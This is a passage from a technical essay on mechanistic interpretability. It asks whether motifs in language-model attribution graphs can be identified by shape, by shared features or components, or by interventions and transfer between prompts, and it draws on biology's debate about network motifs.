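The pruning threshold also affects a graph's profile. When Kenney pruned a single graph at different thresholds, the resulting profiles had cosine similarities between 0.84 and 0.99. The lowest of these is below the similarity between the two least similar task types, but the task-type profiles are averages over many graphs, which are bound to vary less than individual graphs.

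### The null model behind the scores

Kenney describes a null model that preserves the number of arrows at each node and keeps every arrow pointing from an earlier layer to a later one, but the reported scores cannot have come from that model.

Attribution graphs have no two-way edges, since a later feature can't affect an earlier one. If the random graphs obeyed the same rule, any pattern with a two-way edge would have a count of zero in the real graph and in every random one. The mean and standard deviation would both be zero, and *Z* would be undefined. But Kenney reports mean scores between −15 and −17 for five such patterns. When the observed count is zero, a score of −15 means that the average count in the random graphs is 15 standard deviations above zero, so those graphs must have contained many two-way edges. Kenney also reports that three-node cycles are rarer than chance in 98%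 of the graphs. None of the 99 real graphs contains a cycle, and random graphs with only downstream edges couldn't contain one either, so the random graphs Kenney used must have included edges that run upstream.

This probably inflates the feedforward loop's score. If three nodes are joined in a triangle by single arrows pointing in random directions, six of the eight possible arrangements are feedforward loops and two are cycles. In a graph where every arrow points downstream, every such triangle is a feedforward loop. A null model that allows upstream arrows therefore loses about a quarter of these triangles to cycles, and others to patterns with two-way edges. The exact fraction depends on the number of arrows at each node. The random graphs end up with too few feedforward loops, so the real graph looks richer in them than it should.

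Some of the excess of feedforward loops might well survive a correct null model, but it would be less interesting. In a graph whose edges all point downstream, every triangle is a feedforward loop, so the excess would just be an excess of triangles, meaning that connected nodes tend to have neighbours in common.

Such a tendency can have uninteresting causes. Chen, Matejek and colleagues warn that motif counts can mislead when many copies share the same nodes and edges. If ten features in ten successive layers each have an edge to all the later ones, they contain 120 feedforward loops, though an annotator might reasonably put all ten in one supernode. Attribution graphs are dense enough for this to be a concern. Kenney's graph for a request for bomb-making instructions has 69 nodes and 876 edges, so about 37% of all pairs are connected, compared with about 0.6% in the *E. coli* network.

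Biologists had a similar argument soon after motifs became popular. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues (2004) challenged the original work in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, and Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004) replied in *Response to comment on "network motifs"*. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*, summarise one criticism, that the random networks did not properly account for physical distance and compartments. If nodes mostly connect to near neighbours, and *a* connects to *b* and *b* to *c*, then *a* and *c* are probably close together and so more likely to be connected. Loops will then be common whether or not they do anything useful. When researchers used a null model that included spatial separation, the bi-fan, in which two nodes each point to the same two others, replaced the feedforward loop as the most over-represented pattern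 in *E. coli* and yeast.

Lindsey and colleagues observe that in pruned attribution graphs, the last token often has nodes in every layer, while earlier tokens have them only in early layers. A fair null model would have to preserve this uneven distribution of nodes as well as the direction of the edges. *Testing biological network motif significance with exponential random graph models* (2021) fits a statistical model to the real network, then compares the motif counts with those in networks simulated from the model. This approach might be adapted to attribution graphs.

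### Loops with a negative edge

Kenney's count ignores whether each edge has a positive or negative effect, so even a perfect count would treat some quite different loops as the same. Three edges with two possible signs each give eight kinds of loop. Alon calls a loop coherent if the direct path from the first node to the last has the same overall sign as the indirect path, and incoherent if the signs differ. Kenney's count does not separate the two, so it does not confirm that the loops are coherent, which is how Lindsey and colleagues described theirs.

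The Dallas graph that Kenney examined has both kinds of loop. The first runs from a "say a capital" feature in layer 14 through layer 15 to layer 16. Its direct edge from layer 14 to layer 16 is negative, and the other two edges are positive. Kenney interprets the negative edge as suppressing the generic answer. The second loop starts at the same feature and runs through "Austin" features, and all three of its edges are positive. If the middle node is held fixed, increasing the first node should lower the last node in the first loop and raise it in the second. We could not predict this difference from the shape of the loops without the signs of their edges.

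### What feedforward loops do in cells

Edge signs also matter in biology, where the functions of feedforward loops are much better established. Mangan and Alon found in 2003 that coherent loops can delay a response and incoherent ones can speed it up.

A signal activates protein *X*, *X* promotes the production of protein *Y*, and the cell makes *Z* only when both are present. When the signal arrives, *X* is ready almost at once, but *Y* takes time to accumulate, so production of *Z* starts late. When the signal stops, production of *Z* stops immediately. *Description of chemical systems by means of response functions* (2025) explains that this delay keeps the cell from reacting at once to rapid fluctuations in the signal. If *Y* represses *Z* instead, the loop is incoherent, and *Z* rises as soon as *X* appears, then falls back as *Y* builds up. *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits*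 (2026) shows mathematically that this produces a pulse.

Two circuits with the same arrows and signs can still behave differently. In the delay circuit, *Z* requires both *X* and *Y*. *Systems Modeling at Multiple Levels of Regulation* describes a version of the coherent loop in which either one is enough. *Z* then responds to the signal without delay and continues for a while after the signal stops, because *Y* is still present.

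Kenney suggests that feedforward loops in language models may filter evidence as the delay circuit does, but leaves the question open. There is good reason to doubt the analogy. *Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological network motifs* (2021) attributes the loop's essential behaviours to the difference in delay between its two paths and to the rule that combines them at the output. An attribution graph covers a single pass through the network. Nothing accumulates during that pass, and each feature receives all its inputs before it is computed, so a signal on a longer path does not arrive late.

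The combining rule does have a counterpart in a language model, but the graph's shape doesn't show which rule applies. Suppose a feature becomes active when its total input exceeds a threshold, and it receives 0.6 from each of two earlier features. It needs both inputs if the threshold is 1, but only one if the threshold is 0.5. On a prompt where both earlier features are active, the graph has the same two edges with the same weights in either case. To find out which rule applies, we would have to switch off one input and see whether the feature stays active.

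### The dispute over form and function

Some biologists remain confident that motifs are linked to functions. *Network hypermotifs in biological systems* (2026) states that each motif performs distinct information-processing roles, which researchers have analysed mathematically and confirmed in living cells. The critics mostly accept that particular circuits have particular functions, but they object to inferring a circuit's function from its shape.

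Ingram and colleagues tested that inference on the bi-fan. They modelled variants with the mixtures of positive and negative arrows found in yeast, using about 30 differential equations for each variant to describe how proteins bind to DNA and how protein is produced. They then applied steady inputs, simultaneous one-hour pulses, and pulses one after the other. One variant passed its two inputs straight through to its outputs. Another had only positive arrows and needed both inputs before one of its proteins appeared. When they changed only that requirement, so that either input was enough, the circuit behaved as an OR gate instead of an AND gate. They concluded that the bi-fan has no characteristic behaviour.

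Payne and Wagner (2015), in *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*, made the same case by testing every circuit in a small model. The model has three genes, each either on or off, and at every step each gene follows a rule that sets its next state from the current state of all three. There are 2²⁴ possible sets of rules, or nearly 17 million circuits, which fall into 104 shapes. Payne and Wagner started every circuit from each of the eight possible states and recorded the steady state it reached, if any. They counted each pairing of a start state with its steady state as a function, and did the same for each combination of pairings that a single circuit can achieve.

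Every shape could perform at least 12 functions, and the median was 994. The feedforward loop could perform 64, which is every possible pairing of eight start states with eight end states, but so could three unconnected genes. So on this definition, learning that three genes form a feedforward loop rules out no more single functions than learning that they are unconnected. Inferring shape from function is only slightly more reliable, since 77% of the functions could be performed by more than one shape.

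The design somewhat favours this conclusion. Payne and Wagner don't give their arrows signs, and they acknowledge that distinguishing positive from negative arrows would give more shapes, some of which might have fewer functions. Their model also leaves out production and decay rates, so it can't represent the delays and accelerations that Mangan and Alon studied. But leaving out signs makes it closer to Kenney's census, which also groups loops regardless of sign.

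Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, reply that function looks unrelated to shape only because Payne and Wagner defined it too finely. They used the same 104 shapes and the same kind of on-off model but asked how many distinct outcomes a circuit has. The start states that lead to the same outcome form a basin. If *s*ᵢ is the fraction of all states in basin *i*, the basin entropy is

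*S* = −(*s*₁ ln *s*₁ + *s*₂ ln *s*₂ + … )

It is zero when every state leads to the same outcome and highest when each state is its own outcome. They also measured the lengths of the cycles in which a circuit can get stuck.

Shape made a clear difference here. A feedforward loop has one basin and comes to rest in one state under all 128 of its possible sets of rules. A three-gene feedback loop, in which each gene regulates the next around a circle, can have several basins and cycle with a period of 1, 2, 3 or 6 steps. Ahnert and Fink also compared the 13 connected shapes without self-regulation against data from four real networks. Shapes with high basin entropy tended to be rarer than expected by chance, with a correlation of −0.79, and the correlation for cycle lengths was −0.82. Both correlations are between changes from one shape to the next in a list, so they depend partly on the list's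 order.

The two results are compatible. The shape of a feedforward loop ensures that it always ends in a single state, as Ahnert and Fink found, but the rules can make that state any of the eight, as Payne and Wagner found.

The part of function that shape determines is the same for every attribution graph. In Ahnert and Fink's data, whether basin entropy is low or high depends mostly on feedback, which attribution graphs don't have. Any on-off circuit without feedback settles into one state, whether it is a chain, a feed-forward loop or a much larger circuit. Their measures would therefore give the same values for the Dallas graph, an addition graph and a refusal graph, so the best evidence from biology that shape constrains function doesn't help distinguish them.

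A result about how motifs fit together may be more useful. Gorochowski and colleagues, cited in *Testing biological network motif significance*, found that the diversity of ways motifs cluster around a node could predict which nodes are functionally important in the *E. coli* metabolic network. In Kenney's Dallas graph, one "say a capital" feature is the endpoint of five feedforward loops. An experiment could compare the effect of inhibiting features like this one with the effect of inhibiting features that have equally strong edges but fewer loops. If inhibiting the features with more loops changed the answer more, on prompts nobody had used to find the pattern, then shape would have predicted something about the model that we could not read off the edge weights.

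## Evidence from shared features and components

Two subgraphs can have the same shape but share no parts. We can instead ignore shape and compare the parts, since shared parts could help a motif support predictions. But the result depends heavily on what we count as a part.

### Three levels of overlap

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit by one of three lists. The coarsest contains the circuit's nodes, which here are whole MLP layers and attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer). A finer list contains its edges. The finest contains each edge and the signal it carries, because the information one component sends to another can differ between prompts. We can compute the Jaccard similarity, *J*, of two circuits from any of these lists.

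Suppose we trace two circuits and mark each edge with a letter for its signal:

- Circuit 1: P → R (a), Q → R (b), R → S (a), Q → S (c)
- Circuit 2: P → R (a), Q → R (d), R → S (e), T → S (c)

The two circuits share four of five nodes (*J* = 0.8), three of five edges (0.6) and one of seven edge–signal pairs (0.14). If circuits count as the same motif when *J* is above one half, these two match by nodes and by edges but not by edge–signal pairs.

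A finer list doesn't always lower the similarity. If two circuits share four nodes that are all connected to one another, and each circuit also has two nodes of its own, each attached by one edge, they share 4 of their 8 distinct nodes but 6 of their 10 distinct edges. Finer lists make accidental matches rarer because there are more items to choose from. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, has 156 possible nodes under this scheme, 10,296 possible edges and 658,944 possible edge–signal pairs.

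### One task, different signals

Franco and colleagues used the finest list to study indirect object identification, a standard test task in interpretability. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", the model should answer "Mary". Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly, then compared the circuits. Earlier work mostly looked for one circuit for the whole task.

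Their tracing method needs only one run of the model and no transcoder. A head decides how much one token position (the destination) should draw on another (the source) by computing a score:

score = Σₖ *σ*ₖ (*x*_d · *u*ₖ)(*v*ₖ · *x*_s)

Here *x*_d and *x*_s are the model's activations at the destination and the source. The paired directions *u*ₖ and *v*ₖ, and their strengths *σ*ₖ, come from factorising the head's weights. The score is high when the destination activation lies along some *u*ₖ and the source activation lies along the matching *v*ₖ. Each activation is a sum of what earlier components wrote at that position, so the score splits into one term for every combination of an earlier component and a direction. Each combination is a candidate signal. The method ranks the candidates by their estimated contribution to the head's attention, then removes them in order, largest first, until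 the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges, and the procedure repeats on the heads that sent them. The method doesn't trace the causes of signals from MLP layers, so the circuits omit those causes.

The prompts varied in whether the recipient of the object was named first or second in the opening pair of names, and in which of 15 wordings they used, such as sentences starting with "While" or "Then". Franco and colleagues computed the Jaccard distance between every pair of circuits and repeatedly merged the two groups with the smallest average distance between them. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits divided cleanly into two clusters by name order, with no clear subdivision by wording. In Pythia-160M, an open model of similar size from EleutherAI, they formed a larger number of small clusters by wording.

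To see what separated the two GPT-2 clusters, they compared the most typical circuit from each, the one with the smallest average distance to the rest. Many heads received similar signals in both circuits. The exception was head 9 in layer 9, written (9,9), which copies the recipient's name to the output. Its incoming signals in the two circuits arrived at the same token but had a negative cosine similarity.

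In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the recipient comes second. Four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that seems to mean "second item in a parallel pair". Outside this task, the same signal is strong on a "y" that follows an "x" in computer code. Head (8,6) writes a matching signal at the final "to", and (9,9) attends from "to" to "Kelly" because the two signals match. When the recipient comes first, the "second item" signal doesn't help, and (9,9) receives more general signals about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call such interpretations suggestive, but the clusters and the negative similarity don't depend on them.

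A catalogue that compares nodes would record that (9,9) takes part in both circuits, while one that compares signals would separate the two circuits. If this split holds up, we can use the order of names in a new GPT-2 prompt to predict which signals (9,9) will receive before tracing it. For Pythia, the prompt's wording would be a better guide than name order. The categories that suit one model may therefore not suit another, even for the same task.

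Franco and colleagues found a similar result across four languages. They translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model. The model reused components across languages, but the signals were partly language-specific. The circuits clustered first by name order and then, within each order, by language. We could cut the clustering tree near the top and list two motifs, or cut it lower and list about eight, one for each combination of order and language.

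Spanish and Portuguese circuits were the most mixed. Across the six language pairs, the average Jaccard distance correlated with how different the languages are in syntax (0.83) and in ancestry (0.88), and Gemma-2-2B showed nearly the same pattern. But three of the six pairs include English, so the correlation may come largely from the difference between English and the three Romance languages.

High feature overlap can also be uninformative if unrelated texts produce as much. Lindsey and colleagues allowed for this when they compared the features active in Haiku when it read paragraphs with those active when it read their French and Chinese translations. For each layer, they computed the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of features, then did the same for unrelated paragraphs in the same pair of languages. Features in the middle layers were much less language-specific than those near the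 beginning and end.

### Components that turn up everywhere

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether components shared across a task's examples are specific to that task. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores as that example's circuit. They defined the task's circuit as every unit that appeared in at least half of these example circuits.

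They measured reuse, the fraction of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over examples. They also measured the specificity gap, which is how much more accuracy on a task falls when they ablate its own circuit than when they ablate another task's circuit, averaged over the other five tasks. They made both measurements for components (attention heads and whole MLP layers) and for individual MLP neurons, using two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

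| Unit | Reuse, EAP-IG | Reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Component circuits barely change from one example to the next, but they are nearly useless for telling tasks apart. Ablating the circuit for Boolean logic damages addition about as much as ablating the circuit for addition does. Neuron circuits are the reverse. They differ greatly between tasks, but few neurons recur across examples of the same task. (The neuron circuit for indirect objects is an exception to the pattern, because ablating it left accuracy on that task unchanged.)

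Specificity was low because the circuits for different tasks overlapped heavily. With EAP-IG, component circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56, compared with about 0.05 for two random sets that each contain a tenth of the components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six task circuits. Of these, 14 were whole MLP layers and three were attention heads, including an "attention sink", which mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text.

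Earlier studies treated shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm. In 2024, for instance, Merullo and colleagues found that the circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. Li and Subramani object that such overlap could equally come from parts that every task needs. A figure like 78% therefore needs to be compared with the overlap between unrelated tasks before it supports the conclusion, though Li and Subramani's results don't show that Merullo and colleagues were wrong about those two tasks.

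A component should count as evidence for a motif only to the extent that it is more common in instances of the motif than elsewhere. If an MLP layer appears in 95% of the graphs for capital prompts and 90% of all other graphs, finding it in a new graph multiplies the odds that the graph is for a capital prompt by 95/90, or about 1.06. If a neuron appears in 60% of the capital graphs and 1% of the others, finding it multiplies the odds by 60. Plain Jaccard similarity gives the layer and the neuron the same weight.

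Li and Subramani tried to get specific evidence from components by splitting each pair of task circuits into shared and exclusive parts and setting aside the shared ones. This worked for addition, where ablating the components exclusive to its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other tasks, ablating the exclusive components did about as much damage to other tasks as to their own, or more.

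The choice of attribution method mattered even more than the choice of task. On the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.23, less than half the similarity between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. Franco and colleagues found a comparable difference between their method and its predecessor. On indirect objects in Gemma-2-2B, circuits from the older method averaged 688 nodes, while those from the new one averaged 87. Even if the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger, their similarity would be about 0.13. We can't learn much by comparing published circuits unless the same method produced them.

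### A core with a varying periphery

Circuits that overlap little as a whole may still share an important part. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* reports this pattern in graphs that end in a linear probe's score instead of an output token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept, such as toxicity, from the model's activations. Each graph therefore shows what made the concept detectable on a particular prompt.

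Attribution graphs for the same prompt can show different mechanisms depending on their endpoint. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, ablating features found only in the probe graphs cut the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token on any prompt. Ablating features found only in the ordinary graphs changed the next token on every prompt and left the average score at 101.8. Comparing a probe graph with an ordinary one would therefore conflate the two mechanisms.

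The 6- to 21-fold enrichment mentioned earlier is the evidence that graphs for one concept share a core, though it is weaker than it sounds for two reasons. First, a rarely active feature can't predict the concept well over 100 prompts, so choosing the most predictive features tends to select common ones. Second, a ratio doesn't measure how much of each graph is shared. If a random feature appears in 2% of graphs, a feature that is six times as common still appears in only 12%.

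Some members of the core also track something other than the concept. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but it was almost equally active on positive and negative texts. It seems to mark film reviews rather than whether the reviewer liked the film. Another feature appeared in the graphs for 71 reasoning prompts and in none of the graphs for simple recall. It responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", which were common in the questions used to represent reasoning. Either feature could be very useful for identifying the concept in new prompts from the same dataset but of little use elsewhere. The core is therefore projectible over a narrower range than its name suggests.

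Part of the periphery may come from pruning. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, they grouped 27 features into multilingual supernodes. Of these, 20 (74%) were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (37%) remained in all three pruned graphs.

### Overlap depends on the dictionary

Feature overlap also depends on the trained dictionary the features come from, a problem that doesn't arise for heads or neurons. A different dictionary could divide the same activity differently. Suppose a small dictionary has one Texas feature, while a larger one has separate features for Texan cities, Texan law and Texan sport. Because of this feature splitting, prompts about Dallas and about a Texan court could share a feature in the small dictionary but none in the large one, even though the model is the same.

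Lindsey and colleagues look for general mechanisms by finding features and connections that recur across prompts. They call the amount of generalisation they find "only a lower bound", because two distinct features might contribute to the same mechanism.

This is right about splitting, but shared features can also make two mechanisms look more alike than they are. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to law and government in Texas. Its legal meaning has little to do with finding the state capital, though it might matter a great deal on a prompt about a Texan statute. Both graphs would contain the feature, but for different reasons. Similarly, the features for 4 + 5 normally push the model to output "9", but on the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" they also feed later steps that use 9 as an intermediate result on the way to 27. Counting shared features would not reveal this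 change of role.

Training a feature dictionary adds variation unrelated to the model being studied. Sparse autoencoders are related to transcoders but learn to reconstruct activations instead of an MLP layer's computation. Paulo and Belrose showed in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features when only the random starting point differs. Leask and colleagues argued the same year that these dictionaries do not find canonical units, meaning a single complete set of features that can't be broken down further. If so, overlap between two graphs is always relative to a particular dictionary, and a catalogue should name the dictionary it used.

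Using the same dictionary for two graphs makes them comparable, but counting which features are present or absent can greatly overstate how much they differ. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited single facts in Gemma-2-2B, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and compared the graphs before and after with the same transcoder. Across 500 edits, 94.4% of the nodes in the edited model's graph counted as newly present. They then measured how much activations changed on prompts about facts they had not edited, and ignored any change too small to stand out from those, which left only 14.0% of the nodes. Some of the remaining difference may come from the transcoder, which fitted the edited model noticeably worse on the edited prompts.

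Using neurons as the units of a circuit avoids the need for a dictionary, because neurons are part of the model and so are the same for everyone who studies it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, show that neuron circuits can be small enough to manage. Measuring neurons inside the MLP, before the layer mixes their activity into its output, made circuits about 100 times smaller than measuring the output did. Using RelP, they found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form, on held-out sentences built like those used to choose the neurons. They also found small sets of neurons in the instruction-tuned version of the model that map a city to its state, and they could change the model's answer by altering these neurons.

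This may be compatible with the finding that neurons hardly recur between examples. A tenth of the neurons in the models that Li and Subramani studied is about 23,000 to 35,000. If 3.9% of those recur, that is roughly 900 to 1,400 neurons, several times the number that Arora and colleagues needed for verbs. A small, stable set of neurons could produce much of the behavior while the rest of each circuit varies. The tasks and models differ, so this is only a possibility, but it is a reason not to treat low overall overlap as proof that the circuits have nothing in common.

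Going back to learned features would not necessarily help either. When Li and Subramani repeated their tests on Gemma-2-2B with features from sparse autoencoders, the circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

### Lookup tables and a helix

Addition shows how much the choice of units can matter. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found a lookup-table feature for 6 and 9, which leads to an answer ending in 5. The sum 23 + 44 would need the feature for 3 and 4 instead, so the two graphs would have no feature in common at this step. There are 55 possible pairs of final digits if order doesn't matter, and two sums chosen at random will have the same pair only about 2% of the time.

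Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues contrast this picture with work by Kantamneni and colleagues, who present evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry. A helix combines steady progress in one direction with rotation. Suppose the rotation repeats every ten numbers, so that each step of one turns it by 36°. A number ending in 6 then sits at 216° and one ending in 9 at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, the position of numbers ending in 5. For 3 and 4 the angles are 108° and 144°, which add up to 252°, the position of 7. A model can add angles with the identity

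cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*

and its counterpart for the sine, whatever the digits are. On this account, both sums use the same mechanism with different inputs. (Small networks trained on modular addition also arrange numbers in circles.)

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suggest that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structure. A transcoder's training goal doesn't require it to preserve the arrangement of the numbers. A set of narrow features, each covering a small region of the helix, can give the right output on every prompt without revealing that the regions form a curve. Researchers at Goodfire found something similar in GPT-2 on prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Their transcoder produced a feature that was active only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11, whereas earlier work had described a more general comparison.

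The lookup tables may not be an artefact, because the two lines of research studied different models, and a model may use both methods. The two descriptions also lead to different predictions. If Haiku stores separate entries, damaging the one for 6 and 9 should cause errors when it adds numbers ending in those digits, but not in other sums. If it rotates a helix, damaging the rotation that repeats every ten numbers should make the last digit of almost every sum wrong. We can't use an overlap score to predict which will happen, because we choose the units before we compute it.

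### Matching without labels

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also best shows why comparing features is useful. Lindsey and colleagues searched for other texts on which it was active and found tables of astronomical measurements, columns of costs and academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The feature's activity makes sense if the model calculates the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, to get 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model changed the year from 1995 to 1998, as expected because 9 + 9 = 18, which ends in 8.

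The search linked a citation to a sum, which few people would think to group together, using only the identity of a feature and no description of either task. The shared feature then supported a correct prediction about a very different kind of text. The main strength of the criterion is that it doesn't require such descriptions, so a program can apply it to thousands of graphs, and the result doesn't depend on an annotator's choice of supernode labels.

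The main limit of feature overlap is that it can't group instances of an abstract pattern that use different features. If Haiku answers a question about a founder and a company using features for that company, its middle step shares no features with the Texas step, however similar the reasoning. Even the state features that make the Dallas and Oakland graphs interesting to compare add nothing to their overlap. Lowering the threshold would not fix this. The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state of Texas is" probably shares more features with the Dallas prompt than the Oakland prompt does, since it needs Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Yet it has no step from a city to a state, so a catalogue based on overlap would group it with the Dallas prompt before including the Oakland prompt.

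## Evidence from interventions and transfer between prompts

The Texas and California features don't overlap, but we can still compare what happens when we change them. This comparison requires more choices than measuring overlap does, and each choice can change whether the two subgraphs count as the same motif.

### Mapping, interventions and tolerance

Let *S* and *T* be two subgraphs. We choose a mapping *m* that pairs each part of *S* with a part of *T*, a set *I* of interventions on *S*, and a tolerance *ε*. The mapping also has to pair each intervention *i* on *S* with an intervention *m*(*i*) on *T*. Write Δ(*i*, *v*) for the change that *i* causes in part *v*, on some agreed scale. Relative to these choices, *S* and *T* are the same motif if, for every *i* in *I* and every part *v* of *S*,

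|Δ(*i*, *v*) − Δ(*m*(*i*), *m*(*v*))| ≤ *ε*

In one of the feedforward loops compared earlier, loop A, *x* has an effect on *z* of 0.6 through *y* and 0.2 directly. In another, loop B, these effects are reversed. We assume that *y* responds equally to *x* in both. If we only test raising *x* by one unit, *z* rises by 0.8 in both loops and they match perfectly. If we also test raising *x* by one unit while holding *y* fixed, *z* rises by 0.2 in loop A and 0.6 in loop B. Because of this 0.4 difference, the loops match at a tolerance of 0.5 but not at 0.1.

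The comparison also depends on how we map nodes between the graphs. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakens "Texas", but inhibiting "Oakland" should leave "say a capital" unchanged, so a mapping that pairs "Texas" with "say a capital" in the Oakland graph should fail. We could try every possible mapping and keep the one that fits best, but a good fit is weaker evidence the more mappings we try.

A tolerance can also make it unclear which graphs belong in the same category. Suppose inhibiting the middle step lowers the probability of the answer by 30 points in one graph, 38 in another and 46 in a third. With a tolerance of 10 points, the second graph matches both of the others, but they don't match each other. Anyone cataloguing motifs would have to compare every new graph with one fixed example, or require every pair in a category to match.

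### Swapping features between prompts

Lindsey and colleagues moved part of one subgraph into the other, replacing Texas with California, and got "Sacramento". This is in one respect a more demanding test than making corresponding changes to both subgraphs, because two different models might respond alike to corresponding changes even if no feature could be moved between them.

They also tried replacing Texas with places that are not US states. Some of these swaps changed the answer only with a stronger injection, which they take as a hint that the new features fit less naturally into the circuit. If so, the injection strength a swap needs could serve as a graded measure of how well two parts correspond. Whether the category "two-step capital prompt" includes other kinds of place also depends on how strong an injection we allow.

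Their multilingual experiments test more parts of a circuit. Asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, Haiku uses features for the operation (finding an antonym), the operand ("small") and the language of the answer. Lindsey and colleagues replaced each in turn:

- **Operation.** They replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
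- **Operand.** They replaced features for size with features for heat, again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- **Language.** They replaced the early features that detect the language. The answer changed language but was still the opposite of "small".

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese, which is evidence that the operation and operand steps correspond across the three languages. However, the operation swap required unnaturally strong activations. Lindsey and colleagues set the synonym features to six times their activation on the original synonym prompt. The swap began to work at about four times, and this threshold was fairly consistent across languages.

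A hand-picked pair of prompts can't show how widely a swap works, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the planning features on a random sample of 25 poems. They injected "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In the poem they examined most closely, steering towards "green" had an effect only at the line break before the new line, which suggests that the injection did not simply force the model to output the word. It would be useful to know whether the same was true of the 25 sampled poems.

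### Agreement that the method guarantees

Some of the agreement between a graph and an intervention provides no evidence, because the patching method guarantees it. To change a feature, Ameisen and colleagues choose a range of layers and compute in advance the MLP outputs in that range with the feature's contribution altered. They then hold those outputs and the attention patterns fixed, so only layers after the range can respond to the change.

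An edge in the graph also represents a direct effect with attention frozen, and it uses the same weights. So if feature A has a positive edge to feature B, and B reads from the layer where the patch ends, inhibiting A must lower B. Suppose B excites C, and C promotes the output token. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the drop in B is guaranteed, and that the real test is whether C and the output change as the graph predicts.

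If two graphs have an edge of the same weight from A to B, inhibiting A will lower B by the same amount in both. Checking for this agreement just measures the matching edge weight again. To learn anything new, we need to measure effects that pass through at least one more step in the real model.

Ameisen and colleagues usually try several layers and report the one with the largest effect, and they describe their choice of intervention strengths as somewhat ad hoc. Both practices are reasonable for finding out whether an effect exists. But choosing the best layer and strength separately for each graph gives two different mechanisms more chances to look alike.

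Their broader tests are more informative. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph predicts. The rank correlation was 0.72, but this includes some guaranteed direct effects. It also ignores sign, so a feature that rose when it should have fallen could still count towards the correlation.

They also compared how disturbances spread through the real model and through its substitute. One layer after the disturbance, the changes in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew over the following layers, where the substitute reproduced the size of the changes much less accurately than their direction. A tolerance that works for nearby effects may therefore be too strict for distant ones.

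### Many circuits for one task

A transfer test avoids most of these problems. Researchers disable everything in the model except a circuit found on one set of prompts, then measure how well that circuit performs on another set. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used this test in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* to find out whether circuits that look different also work differently.

The experiment used a copying task that involves no meaning. The model sees five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the original five words again, and should respond with the target. The task stayed fixed, and only how common the words were in the model's training data varied, across four frequency bands and a control sample weighted by frequency. To rule out other explanations, all words were lowercase and word length was matched across the bands. The 75 extracted circuits comprise three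 per condition, each from fresh prompts, in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

The extraction method, ACDC, starts with every connection between attention heads and MLP layers and tests them one by one. It replaces what a connection carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the repeated ones. If the model's output barely changes, ACDC removes the connection. Bayat Makou and colleagues then ran every circuit on test prompts from all five conditions, giving a five-by-five table of accuracies for each model and each set of extractions. These are the averages:

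| Model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In every model, circuits from the same band had slightly higher edge overlap (Jaccard similarity) than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable. The circuits work almost equally well on rare and common words, though a researcher who compared only edges might conclude that the model handles the two differently. In the three largest models, even circuits from the same band had an overlap below one half, so a catalogue that used one half as its threshold would list them as different motifs. Yet when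 Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on prompts from another extraction for the same band, it kept between 99% and 102% of its accuracy.

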